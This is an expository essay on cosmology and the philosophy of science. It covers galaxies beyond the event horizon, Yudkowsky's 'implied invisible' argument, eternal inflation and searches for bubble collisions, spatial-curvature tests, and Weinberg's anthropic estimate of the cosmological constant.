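Green light from the galaxy's last year inside the horizon will arrive as radio waves nearly nine kilometres long. The galaxy's image will grow dimmer and change more slowly, but it will never show the galaxy crossing the horizon. After about 2 trillion years, even gamma rays will have wavelengths longer than the whole region we could ever observe, so no instrument could detect them. In theory, though, the galaxy never leaves the observable universe. *Cosmological models (Cargèse lectures 1998)* includes an exercise in proving that once matter has been able to affect us,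 it stays in the observable universe.

Nothing unusual happens in a galaxy that is crossing our event horizon today. Astronomers there would calculate that the Milky Way is crossing theirs. A third galaxy halfway between us, about 8 billion light years from each, will eventually receive the light that both galaxies emit today. Anyone who thinks that galaxies stop existing at the horizon therefore has to specify which galaxy's horizon matters.

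People could also travel beyond the cosmic horizon. Suppose a crewed spaceship leaves Earth now, at almost the speed of light, for a galaxy 12 billion light years away. After about 12 billion years by clocks on Earth, it passes the last point from which a message could reach us. It arrives after about 22 billion years, but we could never learn whether it did.

All of this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, which it may not do if dark energy is changing. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) fits one model of a changing field to recent data and finds a 93.8% probability that the universe will eventually stop expanding and contract, although this figure depends heavily on the starting assumptions. If that happens, light sent today might reach galaxies that we now consider unreachable.

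### Yudkowsky's argument that it still exists

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) discusses a photon sent into an empty part of the sky. Eventually nothing that happens to it can affect us. Yudkowsky thinks it would be silly to conclude that the photon then disappears, because its disappearance would violate conservation of energy and would have to depend on where we are.

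The appeal to energy needs a qualification. Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that an expanding universe has no fixed total energy, and that radiation loses energy as its wavelength grows. But energy is still conserved at every point and in every interaction, and a photon that vanished would break this local rule. A commenter on the essay objected that the rule comes from experiments, so it cannot exclude exceptions where nobody can experiment. That is true, but Yudkowsky's main argument does not require the rule to be certain.

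Yudkowsky mainly argues that our belief about the distant photon follows from our belief in certain equations, which we hold because they are simple and have predicted many observations. The equations imply that the photon keeps going, so this is at least as probable as the equations being true. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the "implied invisible". By contrast, someone who believes without evidence that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way believes in an "additional invisible". The claim that the photon vanishes at the horizon is also of this second kind. Like the theory in which space ends at the edge of a black hole, it leaves fewer things in the world but adds a law.

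The likelihood ratio is again 1, so only the prior odds can separate the two theories. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, he says the statement that a spaceship continues to exist after it crosses the horizon is true but untestable.

Another commenter saw no point in arguing about two beliefs that lead us to expect the same experiences. Yudkowsky answers that someone has to decide whether to launch the colony ship, which benefits only the people who will live at its destination. If the ship stops existing on the way, the launch kills everyone aboard. The two beliefs can therefore justify different decisions.

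### Counting laws or counting objects

The argument depends on measuring a theory's simplicity by the laws it needs, regardless of how many objects obey them. Yudkowsky takes this measure from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that favours hypotheses a short computer program can express. There are 2ⁿ possible messages of n binary digits, so a theory that takes n digits to write down gets a prior probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. A program that describes one galaxy can describe a billion more with the same equations, using more memory without getting longer.

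A law that makes galaxies vanish lengthens the program. If the law takes 20 binary digits to state, the prior odds against it are about a million to one (2²⁰).

Yudkowsky also points out that the known universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought, so a rule that penalised theories for every additional star would have misled astronomers each time.

A critic can reply that a program needs starting conditions as well as laws. To simulate a galaxy exactly, we would have to list the position of every particle, and each additional galaxy would make the list longer. Yudkowsky concedes that the extra particles would count if a theory's predictions depended on their exact positions. But no prediction about our observations depends on the exact positions of particles beyond the horizon, so a general description of how matter is distributed is enough.

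The vanishing law depends on our location, since the horizon is ours. But as one commenter pointed out, a program that predicts what we see has to contain our location anyway, so the law could reuse it and be penalized only for its own complexity. Otherwise, the law would also need about 39 binary digits to pick out our galaxy among 400 billion, which would make it far less probable.

The hardest question for Yudkowsky is why shorter descriptions should be more probable. Preferring them has worked well where scientists could check the results, but nobody can check beyond the horizon. William of Ockham's maxim warns against multiplying "entities", so a critic could take it literally and count galaxies instead of laws. No observation would show that this critic was wrong about the departed galaxy. However, the critic would have to explain why counting galaxies failed whenever better telescopes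 made a check possible.

### From a tested theory to unseen regions

Tegmark generalizes the argument in Scientific American's *Are Parallel Universes Unscientific Nonsense?*, saying that anyone who takes a well-supported theory seriously must also take its untestable implications seriously. He adds that this does not prove that the unseen regions exist. Someone who rejects them can try to show that the theory is false or that it does not imply them, but cannot keep the theory and discard an implication just because they dislike it.

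The argument is strong for a galaxy we have photographed. We know the galaxy existed, and well-tested physics describes what stars and gas do over the following billions of years and gives no reason for them to vanish.

General relativity alone cannot show that there are galaxies in regions nobody has ever seen, because it does not determine how much matter there is. Its equations also allow a huge ball of galaxies surrounded by empty space. To conclude that there are galaxies 100 billion light years away, cosmologists need an auxiliary hypothesis, the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. Davis notes that observations support it within the region we can see, for volumes more than about 300 million light years in radius. Inflation, a theory of rapid early expansion, could explain why the principle would hold farther out, and Tegmark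 says that almost all versions of inflation produce an infinite space. But inflation has less support than general relativity, and some versions produce a finite space.

We have good reason to expect galaxies just past the edge of the observable universe. If matter stopped exactly there, we would be at the centre of everything, which Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (2023) calls a remarkable coincidence. The claim is also testable in principle, because the edge keeps moving outward. Since discovering the microwave background in the 1960s, astronomers have received light from gas about 60 light years farther out, and they have not found an end to the gas. Sixty light years is tiny compared with 45 billion, but longer observation would extend the test. Ord argues that the limit of what is observable in principle is 79.4 billion light years, since future travellers could look outward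 from wherever they had reached. He adds that theories about what lies beyond this limit may still be scientific.

Whether a galaxy is observable can also depend on when the observer lives. Davis describes astronomers in the distant future who can detect only our own small group of galaxies. All the others will have faded from view, along with the microwave background. Without records from our time, these astronomers would have little reason to believe in other galaxies or in the expansion of space, even though both would be real.

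### How far the extrapolation can go

George Ellis, whose joint complaint with Joseph Silk led to the Munich workshop, accepts that galaxies exist beyond the edge of the observable universe. In Scientific American's *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?*, he objects to claims about what happens a thousand times farther away, or infinitely far. He argues that uncertainty increases with distance and that very different universes fit everything we see. Space might close up on itself, matter might give way to endless emptiness, or space and time might end.

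Suppose we are 99% sure that galaxies continue for another 46 billion light years, and equally sure about each further stretch of that length if they continue through the one before. We should then be 90% sure that they continue for ten stretches, 37% sure for a hundred and 0.004% sure for a thousand. A defender of the cosmological principle can fairly answer that the stretches should not be treated separately. If a single process such as inflation made a vast region uniform, we can be as confident about the whole region as we are about the process, and our confidence falls sharply only beyond that region. But we are then uncertain about the process, which nobody has observed directly.

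A closed universe shows how little the data settle. Its space curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, so it has a finite volume and no edge. The radius of the curve is

R = 14.4 billion light years / √|Ω|,

where Ω measures how much curvature contributes to the expansion, on a scale where matter contributes 0.31 and dark energy 0.69. If the size of Ω were 0.0001, current surveys could not distinguish it from zero. Yet space would then be finite, about 9 trillion light years around, with about 140,000 times the volume of the observable universe. Every galaxy that has crossed our event horizon would still exist in it, but an infinite number of others would not.

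Ellis (2006), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, points out that if space were small enough for light to have travelled all the way around it, we could see everything there is, including our own galaxy when it was younger. The microwave background should then contain matching circles in different parts of the sky. Astronomers have looked for these circles and found none, which rules out many small universes but not large finite ones.

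Tegmark shares some of Ellis's caution, noting that no experiment has ever found anything truly infinite. They disagree more about regions with different constants of nature, such as the bubble universes that some versions of inflation imply. Extrapolating from the galaxies around us gives us reason to expect more galaxies like them, but not different constants, so the case for such regions has to come from the physics that would produce them.

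## Bubble universes and the traces they could leave

Most physicists who believe in regions with other constants of nature think inflation produced them. Inflation would have expanded space enormously in a tiny fraction of a second, before hot matter filled it. In the usual version, a field called the inflaton held a large amount of energy that barely thinned out as space grew. Such energy speeds up expansion, as dark energy does today, but the inflaton's energy would have been far denser than dark energy.

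Cosmologists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which stretches every distance by a factor of e, about 2.72. In *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation*, Kleban and Schillo (2012) estimated that explaining our universe takes about 60 e-folds, which multiply distances by about 10²⁶. So much stretching would explain why space looks nearly flat and why the microwave background has almost the same temperature in every direction. Inflation also explains where galaxies came from. Quantum fluctuations in the inflaton left some places denser than others by about one part in 100,000, and gravity later pulled matter towards the denser places.

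### Why inflation might never end everywhere

Like the field that may explain dark energy, the inflaton rolls down a gentle slope, and inflation ends in a region when the field reaches the bottom. Quantum fluctuations add random steps up or down. High on some slopes, the random step during one e-fold is as large as the distance the field rolls, so the field climbs in some regions, which keep inflating. Kleban and Schillo call this slow-roll eternal inflation.

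The inflating regions grow so quickly that they do not run out. In one e-fold, volume increases by a factor of e³, or about 20. If inflation ends in half of the volume during that time, the remaining half is about ten times as large as the whole volume was before. The inflating volume shrinks only if inflation ends in more than 95% of it during each e-fold.

Inflation can also be eternal if the field gets stuck in a hollow partway down the slope. While the field stays in this state, called a false vacuum, space keeps inflating at a constant rate. The field can escape by quantum tunnelling through the side of the hollow, much as a particle escapes from a radioactive nucleus. The tunnelling happens at random in a tiny region, which becomes a bubble of lower energy. The bubble's wall accelerates outward and soon approaches the speed of light.

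Osborne, Senatore and Smith explain in *Collisions with other Universes* (2013) that new bubbles keep forming but never fill space, because the false vacuum between them expands too fast. Inflating space has an event horizon like ours, and a bubble's wall can never travel more than one horizon distance, as measured when the bubble forms. Two bubbles that form at the same time more than twice that distance apart will therefore never meet.

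In this picture, our universe is the inside of one bubble. After tunnelling, the field inside the bubble must have rolled down a second gentle slope, giving about 60 more e-folds of ordinary inflation. Otherwise galaxies could not have formed.

### How far the evidence goes

Observations support the last stage of this story, ordinary inflation. Most models predict that the early fluctuations were almost equally strong at all sizes, but slightly stronger at the largest. Cosmologists describe this with the spectral index, which is 1 if the strengths are equal. *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) finds an index of 0.9745 ± 0.0029, clearly below 1. However, two of the most popular models, Starobinsky inflation and Higgs inflation, predict values too low by 4.7σ and 3.7σ. The disagreement shrinks to 2.3σ and 1.5σ if space is slightly curved, and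 other models predict a higher index. The data therefore test particular models more severely than they test inflation in general.

Eternal inflation is an extrapolation from this. Slow-roll eternal inflation requires fluctuations about as large as the average density, roughly 100,000 times stronger than those we observe, and they would have occurred long before anything we can see. In *What can the observation of nonzero curvature tell us?*, Guth and Nomura (2012) calculate that about 500 e-folds separate the eternal stage from the observable stage in one simple model, and about a million in another.

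Physicists have tested quantum tunnelling thoroughly, but they have no evidence that the inflaton has a false vacuum. String theorists expect many false vacua, and bubbles with different constants, because of the landscape, but this expectation is no more secure than string theory itself. Someone who is 90% sure that inflation happened, 50% sure that inflation would be eternal if it happened, and 50% sure that eternal inflation would produce bubbles with other constants should give those bubbles a probability of about 23%. Inferring unseen consequences from a theory is as valid here as it is for galaxies beyond the horizon, but the theory here is much less certain.

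### A disc in the oldest light

A bubble that formed close enough to ours could have collided with it, disturbing the inflaton on one side of our bubble. The disturbance could spread no faster than light, so it would have affected only part of our space. The microwave background reaches us from a sphere of gas centred on us. If the edge of the disturbed region crosses that sphere, it cuts off a cap, which we would see as a disc on the sky, slightly warmer or colder than its surroundings.

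Feeney, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *First Observational Tests of Eternal Inflation*, carried out the first search for such discs. They assumed that a collision changes the temperature at an angle θ from the disc's centre by the fraction

δT/T = z₀ + (z₁ − z₀) × (1 − cos θ) / (1 − cos θ₁),

where z₀ is the change at the centre, z₁ is the change at the edge and θ₁ is the disc's angular radius. The change is zero outside the disc, so the temperature jumps at the edge unless z₁ is zero. The general shape follows from the geometry of two colliding bubbles, but no theory predicts the values of z₀ and z₁.

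The team used seven years of data from WMAP, a NASA satellite that mapped the microwave background, and left out the 29% of the sky where the Milky Way and other bright sources interfere. People easily see patterns in random spots, so the team automated the search and set its thresholds using a simulated sky with no collisions. One program picked out round patches and another looked for circular edges. For each patch, the team then calculated how probable the data would be if a collision had left a disc there, compared with an ordinary fluctuation, averaging over the disc's possible sizes and strengths.

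The first program found 15 patches, and the team discarded four that overlapped the Milky Way. None of the other 11 had a clear circular edge, and the data in each were at least 45 times as probable without a collision as with one. Four of the 11 looked more like collisions than the false alarms in the simulated sky did, but not enough to favour a collision.

The team concluded with 68% confidence that a theory should predict fewer than 1.6 detectable collisions across the whole sky. A short calculation gives the same figure. If a theory predicts N detectable collisions on average, the chance of finding none in the 70.6% of the sky they searched is

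P(none) = e^(−0.706 N).

If all values of N seemed equally likely beforehand, there is now a 68% probability that N is below 1.6.

Two later searches of the same satellite's data also found no evidence of collisions. Feeney, Johnson and McEwen (2012), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Detection Algorithm for Early-Universe Relics in the Cosmic Microwave Background*, used better filters that could find discs of any size. Their limit was fewer than 4.0 detectable collisions at 95% confidence. This is no weaker than the first search's limit, which is about 4.2 at that level by the calculation above. Osborne and colleagues analysed the whole usable sky at once and compared it with 5,000 simulated skies without collisions. Of the simulated skies, 48.6% gave stronger apparent evidence for a collision than the real one. Osborne's team also looked for the combined effect of many faint collisions and found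 no sign of it.

Better maps of the microwave background cannot improve these limits much. According to *Forecasting constraints from the cosmic microwave background on eternal inflation* (Feeney, Elsner and colleagues, 2015), the main obstacle is the background's random fluctuations, which can hide a faint disc however precisely astronomers measure them. Polarisation data from the European satellite Planck could improve the sensitivity by up to about 30%, and a perfect instrument would do only slightly better. A different method, which combines microwave maps with galaxy surveys to measure the motion of distant gas, might eventually improve the sensitivity much more.

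### What a disc would show, and what its absence shows

A clear disc would be strong evidence for the bubble theory, because ordinary fluctuations rarely produce one. A physicist who gives the theory even odds might put the chance of a detectable disc at 5% if the theory is true, and the chance of a convincing imitation at 0.1% if it is false. Finding a disc would then raise her probability for the theory from 50% to 98%, while finding none would lower it only to 48.7%.

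She has good reason to put the chance of a disc so low. Bubbles may form so rarely that none ever reached ours. Even if one did, inflation inside our bubble would have weakened the mark it left. In the formula Feeney and colleagues used for their 2015 forecast, the main part of the signal shrinks by a factor of e for each extra e-fold, so ten more e-folds would make it about 22,000 times weaker. A supporter can therefore explain a failure to find discs by assuming that bubbles are rare or that inflation lasted slightly longer, and neither assumption is far-fetched.

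A disc would also leave much of the theory untested. Osborne and colleagues write that it would reveal an earlier period of eternal inflation and show that the inflaton has at least two vacua, but would only hint at a whole landscape of them. A disc would be evidence of one other bubble. Belief in the rest, including those too far away ever to touch ours, would still depend on the theory, which would then be much better supported.

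### Why the inside of a bubble is open

Measuring the curvature of space could provide stronger evidence against the theory. In flat space, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. They add up to more in closed space, which curves like a sphere, and to less in open space, which curves like a saddle.

A bubble should contain open space because of how time passes inside it. Imagine a crowd of clocks that start together where the bubble forms and fly apart at every speed below that of light. Moving clocks run slow, so a clock that has travelled a distance r in time t shows

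τ = √(t² − r²/c²).

The field inside the bubble has the same value wherever τ is the same. People in the bubble would therefore regard all the places where the clocks show, say, one second as space at a single moment. That space is infinite and has an open geometry, even though someone outside would see a bubble of finite size.

Ordinary inflation then flattens the space. Curvature's contribution to the expansion, Ωₖ, is positive for open space and negative for closed space. Guth and Nomura note that each e-fold reduces Ωₖ by a factor of e², or about 7.4. We could therefore detect the bubble's original curvature only if inflation stopped soon after the universe became flat enough for galaxies to form.

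### The threshold

Even after a very long period of inflation, space would not be perfectly flat. Quantum fluctuations would leave our region slightly denser or less dense than average, which looks like a small curvature. Kleban and Schillo point out that the same fluctuations produce the hot and cold spots in the microwave background. Since the spots differ from the average temperature by only about one part in 100,000, the curvature from fluctuations should be similarly small. They calculate that fluctuations alone are extremely unlikely to produce a curvature parameter Ωₖ above 0.0001 or below −0.0001.

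A bubble's own geometry can only make space more open, so Kleban and Schillo, like Guth and Nomura, conclude that clearly closed space would refute the idea that our universe began as a bubble.

| Measured curvature | Slow-roll eternal inflation in our recent past | Origin in a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, Ωₖ below −0.0001 | Refuted | Refuted |
| Nearly flat, between −0.0001 and 0.0001 | Allowed | Allowed |
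| Open, Ωₖ above 0.0001 | Refuted | Allowed |

"Recent past" here means just before the inflation whose effects we can observe. Kleban and Schillo acknowledge that slow-roll eternal inflation could have happened earlier, with a false vacuum in between. They also say that inflation might exit a false vacuum by some unknown process that produces closed space. Refuting a bubble origin therefore depends on an auxiliary hypothesis about how bubbles form, but physicists understand that process well enough that giving up the hypothesis would be hard to justify.

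### The newest measurements

Astronomers measure curvature by comparing the apparent size of distant features with their known size. In open space, a distant object looks smaller than it would in flat space. Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025), in *It's All 0k*, explain that for small curvatures the effect is noticeable in the microwave background but negligible for the much closer galaxies that DESI observes. The distances DESI measures are about 1.5% shorter than the standard model predicts from the microwave background. Slightly open space would remove most of the mismatch, but so would dark energy that changes with time.

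According to *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026), Planck's 2018 measurements, taken alone, instead favoured closed space at more than 3σ, although most other evidence agreed with flat space. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) reports that newer versions of the Planck data still favour closed space, but much less strongly. Adding DESI's galaxy data moves the result to the open side. In *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) left out the microwave background and compared supernova distances with DESI's measurements of the expansion rate.

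| Analysis | Data | Ωₖ | Deviation from flat space |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* | Planck | −0.0087 ± 0.006 | Closed, about 1.4σ |
| *SPT-3G D1* | Two ground-based microwave telescopes | −0.0006 ± 0.008 | None |
| *SPT-3G D1* | The same, with Planck and DESI | 0.0027 ± 0.0012 | Open, 2.5σ |
| Chen and Zaldarriaga | Microwave background and DESI | 0.0023 ± 0.0011 | Open, 2σ |
| Chudaykin and colleagues | Microwave background and more DESI data | 0.0030 ± 0.0011 | Open, 2.7σ |
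| Chudaykin and colleagues | The same, with supernovae and changing dark energy | 0.0017 ± 0.0013 | Open, 1.5σ |
| Turner and colleagues | Supernovae and DESI | 0.22 to 0.33, each ± about 0.12 | Open, about 2σ |

The results that favor open space are not independent, since they all use DESI data. They also depend on how cosmologists treat the other data. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports a deviation of 2.4σ, which falls below 2σ with a different analysis of the Planck data. The best-fit values of Turner and colleagues have the same sign as those from the microwave background but are about 100 times larger. When Turner and colleagues removed the nearer supernovae, the preference for open space weakened in all three of their supernova collections and disappeared in one.

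The bubble theory has therefore survived so far, but the test is still crude. The uncertainty in the best measurement, 0.0011, is 11 times the threshold. An Ωₖ of −0.0005 would be strong evidence against a bubble origin, but current surveys could not distinguish it from zero. Chen and Zaldarriaga expect that a proposed survey of more distant galaxies would detect curvature at more than 5σ if it is as large as the present data suggest. Kleban and Schillo think that radio maps of hydrogen in the early universe could eventually reach the threshold.

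If astronomers confirm a value near 0.003, space would have a radius of curvature of about 260 billion light years, nearly six times the distance to the gas that emitted the microwave background. That would rule out slow-roll eternal inflation just before the inflation we observe. Guth and Nomura would conclude that our universe began as a bubble, but they reason within a theory that already includes a multiverse. Chudaykin and colleagues describe an alternative in which a small universe was open from the start and then inflated only briefly. Open curvature would favour a bubble origin over a long period of slow-roll inflation, but not necessarily over this alternative.

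The value would also agree with an earlier prediction. In 2006, Kleban and three other physicists argued that long inflation is rare in the string landscape, while inflation that is too short prevents galaxies from forming. Under their assumptions, Ωₖ should lie between 0.0004 and 0.02. Chudaykin and colleagues find it "amazing" that the current estimate falls in the middle of this range. The agreement deserves some weight, but the upper end of the range is 50 times the lower end, and nobody has shown that long inflation is rare. Chudaykin and colleagues also warn that tunnelling followed by the right amount of inflation requires a sharp peak on an otherwise gentle slope, and they concede that such models are inelegant.

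### Whether other bubbles belong to science

In *Defend the integrity of physics* (Nature, 2014), Ellis and Silk asked what evidence would persuade a theory's supporters to abandon it, and held that a theory is not scientific if no such evidence exists. They objected that a multiverse containing every combination of constants can explain whatever astronomers observe. They knew that a measurement of curvature could refute one version of the multiverse, but replied that this would prove nothing about the many others.

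Ellis and Silk's objection is convincing for bubble collisions, since no number of failed searches would force anyone to abandon the theory. It is less convincing for curvature, because Guth and Nomura stated in advance that closed space beyond the threshold would exclude the eternally inflating multiverse as physicists then understood it. Someone could still believe in other universes after that result, as Ellis and Silk rightly say. But the main reason for believing in bubble universes is that the process that made ours would also make others, and closed space would be strong evidence that no such process made ours.

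The cosmologist Sean Carroll replied in *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018) that scientists should evaluate a multiverse theory like any other, by asking how well it explains the data and updating their probabilities with Bayes' rule. He argued that cosmologists cannot avoid the subject, because what lies beyond the horizon may affect how we should understand what we see. He does not think a theory has to be falsifiable to be scientific.

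Both traces support Carroll's main point, because a disc or a measurable curvature would change the odds, so the likelihood ratio is not always 1. It would also be strange to call the bubble theory scientific if bubbles form often enough to collide with ours and unscientific if they form a little less often. But Carroll's method does not make the evidence stronger. The searches for discs have barely changed the odds, and the hint of open space is weak. Confidence in other bubbles still depends mostly on a person's prior odds and on how far they trust the extrapolation from ordinary inflation.

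In her book *Existential Physics* (2022), Sabine Hossenfelder argues that science cannot show whether unobservable universes exist. She reasons that physicists can describe what we observe without assuming that such universes are real, so anyone who believes in them has gone beyond science. She does not object to the calculations or say that the belief is false.

A collision would be an exception to this argument, because the other bubble would have left a visible mark, and physicists would need that bubble to explain the disc. Open curvature is a harder case for her opponents. A physicist could use the equations of tunnelling to explain the shape of our space without saying whether tunnelling also produced bubbles elsewhere. But to deny that it did, the physicist would have to add a rule that stops tunnelling everywhere else, like the law that makes galaxies vanish at the horizon.

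Hossenfelder's standard, applied strictly, would also rule out belief in galaxies that have crossed the event horizon, and few physicists would give up that belief. They have less reason to reject her caution about bubble universes, because the theory's distinctive predictions have not yet passed a demanding test.

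## Predicting the cosmological constant from universes we cannot see

Supporters of bubble universes can point to one prediction made before the measurement. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg supposed that the energy of empty space differs from region to region, and calculated how large it could be in a region where galaxies form. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The energy of empty space that would explain this acceleration is a few hundred times smaller than Weinberg's limit, whereas direct calculations had been off by dozens of powers of ten. Physicists call Weinberg's prediction anthropic, meaning that it predicts what observers should see, given that only some regions contain observers.

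### An estimate 120 powers of ten too large

Quantum fields never come completely to rest, so even empty space should contain energy. Physicists can calculate part of it. Weinberg (2000), in *The Cosmological Constant Problems*, reported that fluctuations of gravity at energies up to nearly the Planck energy give a density about 10¹²⁰ times larger than observations allow. Physics at such energies is uncertain, but Weinberg (2005), in *Living in the Multiverse*, counted only known fields at energies below about 100 GeV and still got a value 10⁵⁶ times too large. Other contributions could cancel this one, but they would have to match it to 56 decimal places, and nobody knows why they would.

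In *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation*, Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) point out that the usual calculation of vacuum energy gives empty space the wrong pressure. A better calculation misses the observed value by about as much.

The measured density of vacuum energy is about 6 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, the mass of three or four hydrogen atoms. This is 2.3 times the average density of matter today. Why we live when the two are comparable is a second puzzle, because expansion dilutes matter but not vacuum energy. Matter outweighed vacuum energy by more than 400 to 1 when distances were a tenth of today's, and vacuum energy will outweigh matter by 2,300 to 1 when distances are ten times today's.

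### Weinberg's upper limit

A galaxy begins as a ball of matter slightly denser than its surroundings. The ball expands with the rest of the universe, but its extra gravity slows it until it stops and collapses. Vacuum energy opposes this by pushing space apart twice as strongly as the same density of matter pulls it together. Once the ball's density falls below twice the vacuum energy density ρ_V, the repulsion is stronger than the ball's gravity and the ball never collapses.

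A ball therefore has to stop expanding before it gets that thin. Suppose that at some early time the average density of matter was ρ̄ and the ball was denser by a fraction δ. It collapses only if

ρ_V < (500/729) × ρ̄ × δ³.

We can turn this into a limit that depends on when galaxies formed. The condition is equivalent to ρ_V being less than 4/27 of the density the ball would have at its largest size if there were no vacuum energy. That density is 9π²/4, or about 22, times the average density of the universe at the moment when the ball finishes collapsing. Multiplying the two factors gives π²/3, or about 3.3. If distances have grown by a factor of 1 + z since the galaxy formed, and ρ₀ is the average density of matter today, then

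ρ_V < (π²/3) × ρ₀ × (1 + z)³.

The most distant galaxies known in 1987 had a redshift of z ≈ 4.5. According to *Cosmology and Gravitation* (2015), this puts the upper limit on the cosmological constant's energy density at about 550 times the present density of matter. Astronomers later found small galaxies at z ≈ 10, which raises the limit to about 4,000 times. New telescopes can only raise it further, because each earlier galaxy they find is evidence that some regions were dense enough to collapse despite a stronger cosmic repulsion.

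Weinberg called the limit a big improvement over an error of 120 powers of ten, but "not good enough". The measured value is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the limit, and a limit alone cannot explain why.

### The 1998 calculation

Few observers should live in universes where galaxies can only just form. Observers in a multiverse should expect a typical value of the vacuum energy, not the largest possible one. In 1998 Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant*, worked out what is typical. The probability that a random astronomer measures ρ_V is

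P_obs(ρ_V) = A(ρ_V) P(ρ_V) / ∫ A(ρ_V) P(ρ_V) dρ_V,

where P(ρ_V) describes how common universes with that vacuum energy are, and A(ρ_V) is the average number of astronomers in each. The integral makes the probabilities add up to one.

They took P to be constant. Galaxies can form only if the vacuum energy lies in a tiny part of the range that particle physics allows, and a smooth distribution hardly changes over such a small part unless something special happens at zero. They knew of nothing special about zero vacuum energy. Similarly, we would not expect temperatures in Antarctic ice to cluster around zero degrees Fahrenheit, because that temperature has no physical significance for ice.

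They took A to be proportional to the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies. In the simplest version of their model, the probability of measuring a vacuum energy larger than ρ_V is

P(>ρ_V) = e^(−β), with β = (1 / 2σ²) × (729 ρ_V / 500 ρ̄)^(2/3),

where σ is the typical size of the early differences in density. The expression in brackets comes from the condition for collapse. In the version they preferred, half of all astronomers measure less than 0.49 times the average value. Only 5% measure less than 0.02 times the average, and only 5% measure more than 3.7 times.

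Martel and colleagues also said that their argument would not explain the vacuum energy if its true value turned out to be more than a hundred times smaller than the average. Weinberg recalled that the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* objected to publishing anthropic calculations, and that they persuaded the editor by stressing that a small enough vacuum energy would be a strong reason to abandon the anthropic explanation. This was a real possibility, because galaxy counts from 1986 had suggested a value too small to fit that explanation.

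The supernova measurements then gave a vacuum energy 2.3 times the density of matter. Weinberg put the probability of a value this small or smaller at between 5% and 12%. With better data in 2005, he got 15.6% and a median vacuum energy of 13.3 times the density of matter. The result depends on how large a clump of matter must be to keep the heavy elements its first stars produce, since planets need them. Halving the assumed radius lowers the probability to 7.2%.

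A probability of 15.6% is unremarkable alone, but it is far higher than some alternatives give. If there were a single universe whose vacuum energy was equally likely to have any value up to 10⁵⁶ times the measured one, the chance of a value this small would be 10⁻⁵⁶. The comparison is much less clear if some undiscovered principle fixes the vacuum energy, because nobody knows how probable such a principle would make the observed value.

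### Later calculations with stars

More detailed models of galaxies have weakened the prediction. In *Galaxy Formation Efficiency and the Multiverse Explanation of the Cosmological Constant* (2018), Barnes, Elahi and colleagues simulated universes with between zero and 300 times our vacuum energy. They kept the early universe and the physics of star formation the same and changed only the later expansion. Even ten times the vacuum energy made little difference to the number of stars, because star formation in our universe peaked 3.5 billion years after the Big Bang, before the acceleration began. They concluded that the effect on galaxies is too gradual to explain the observed value unless it is combined with a suitable measure.

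Sorini and colleagues used equations instead of a simulation, so they could follow star formation into the far future and test vacuum energies up to 100,000 times ours. In a universe like ours, about 27% of ordinary matter eventually becomes stars. The share falls below 5% only when the vacuum energy is more than 100 times ours.

Our value looks low because, if all values are equally common, most stars are in universes with more vacuum energy. Universes with between 1 and 100 times our vacuum energy are 99 times as common as universes with less than ours. Each universe in the larger group turns at least 5% of its matter into stars, compared with at most 27% in the smaller group. The larger group therefore contains at least 18 times as many stars, which leaves at most a 5% chance of measuring a value as low as ours. Including universes with even more vacuum energy lowers the chance to 0.5%.

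| Calculation | What stands in for observers | Median, compared with our value | Chance of a value as small as ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg, 2000 | Matter in galaxies | Not given | 5% to 12% |
| Weinberg, 2005 | Matter in large clumps | 5.8 times | 15.6% |
| Weinberg, 2005 | The same, with half the radius | Not given | 7.2% |
| Sorini and colleagues, 2024 | Matter that becomes stars | 539 times | 0.5% |

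The drop from 15.6% to 0.5% weakens the evidence by a factor of about 30 and undermines the claim that we measured about the value we should have expected. It does not restore the original puzzle, because 0.5% is still far larger than 10⁻⁵⁶.

Sorini and colleagues conclude that either anthropic reasoning fails here or other quantities also vary between universes. Letting other quantities vary does not necessarily help, because the condition for collapse contains δ³. If early density differences were ten times larger, galaxies could form with 1,000 times more vacuum energy. *Naturalness* (2022) lists this as a loophole in Weinberg's argument. Weinberg cites a reply by Jaume Garriga and Alexander Vilenkin, who pointed out that the theory would still predict the ratio of ρ_V to σ³. This narrower prediction no longer explains by itself why the vacuum energy is small.

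### How many vacua the argument needs

The argument works only if some universes have a vacuum energy as small as ours. If the possible values run up to 10¹²⁰ times the measured one, there must be at least about 10¹²⁰ vacua, spread fairly evenly. With the usual figure of 10⁵⁰⁰, string theory would have far more than enough. With 10¹⁰⁰, the lowest estimate Weinberg quotes, probably none would have an energy as small as ours. If the de Sitter conjecture is true, string theory has no vacua with positive energy, not even long-lived ones, so the range of values would have to come from somewhere else.

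### Why infinity makes proportions ambiguous

A typical value is easy to define for a finite collection of universes. Eternal inflation produces infinitely many, and then the proportion with some property depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose we number the universes and that those with odd numbers have a small vacuum energy. In the order

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, …

half of any long stretch is odd. Now we list the same universes by taking two odd numbers and then one even number:

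1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Every universe still appears exactly once, but 200 of the first 300 have odd numbers. Taking 99 odd numbers for each even one would make the proportion of odd numbers 99%. The measure has to specify which way of counting is correct.

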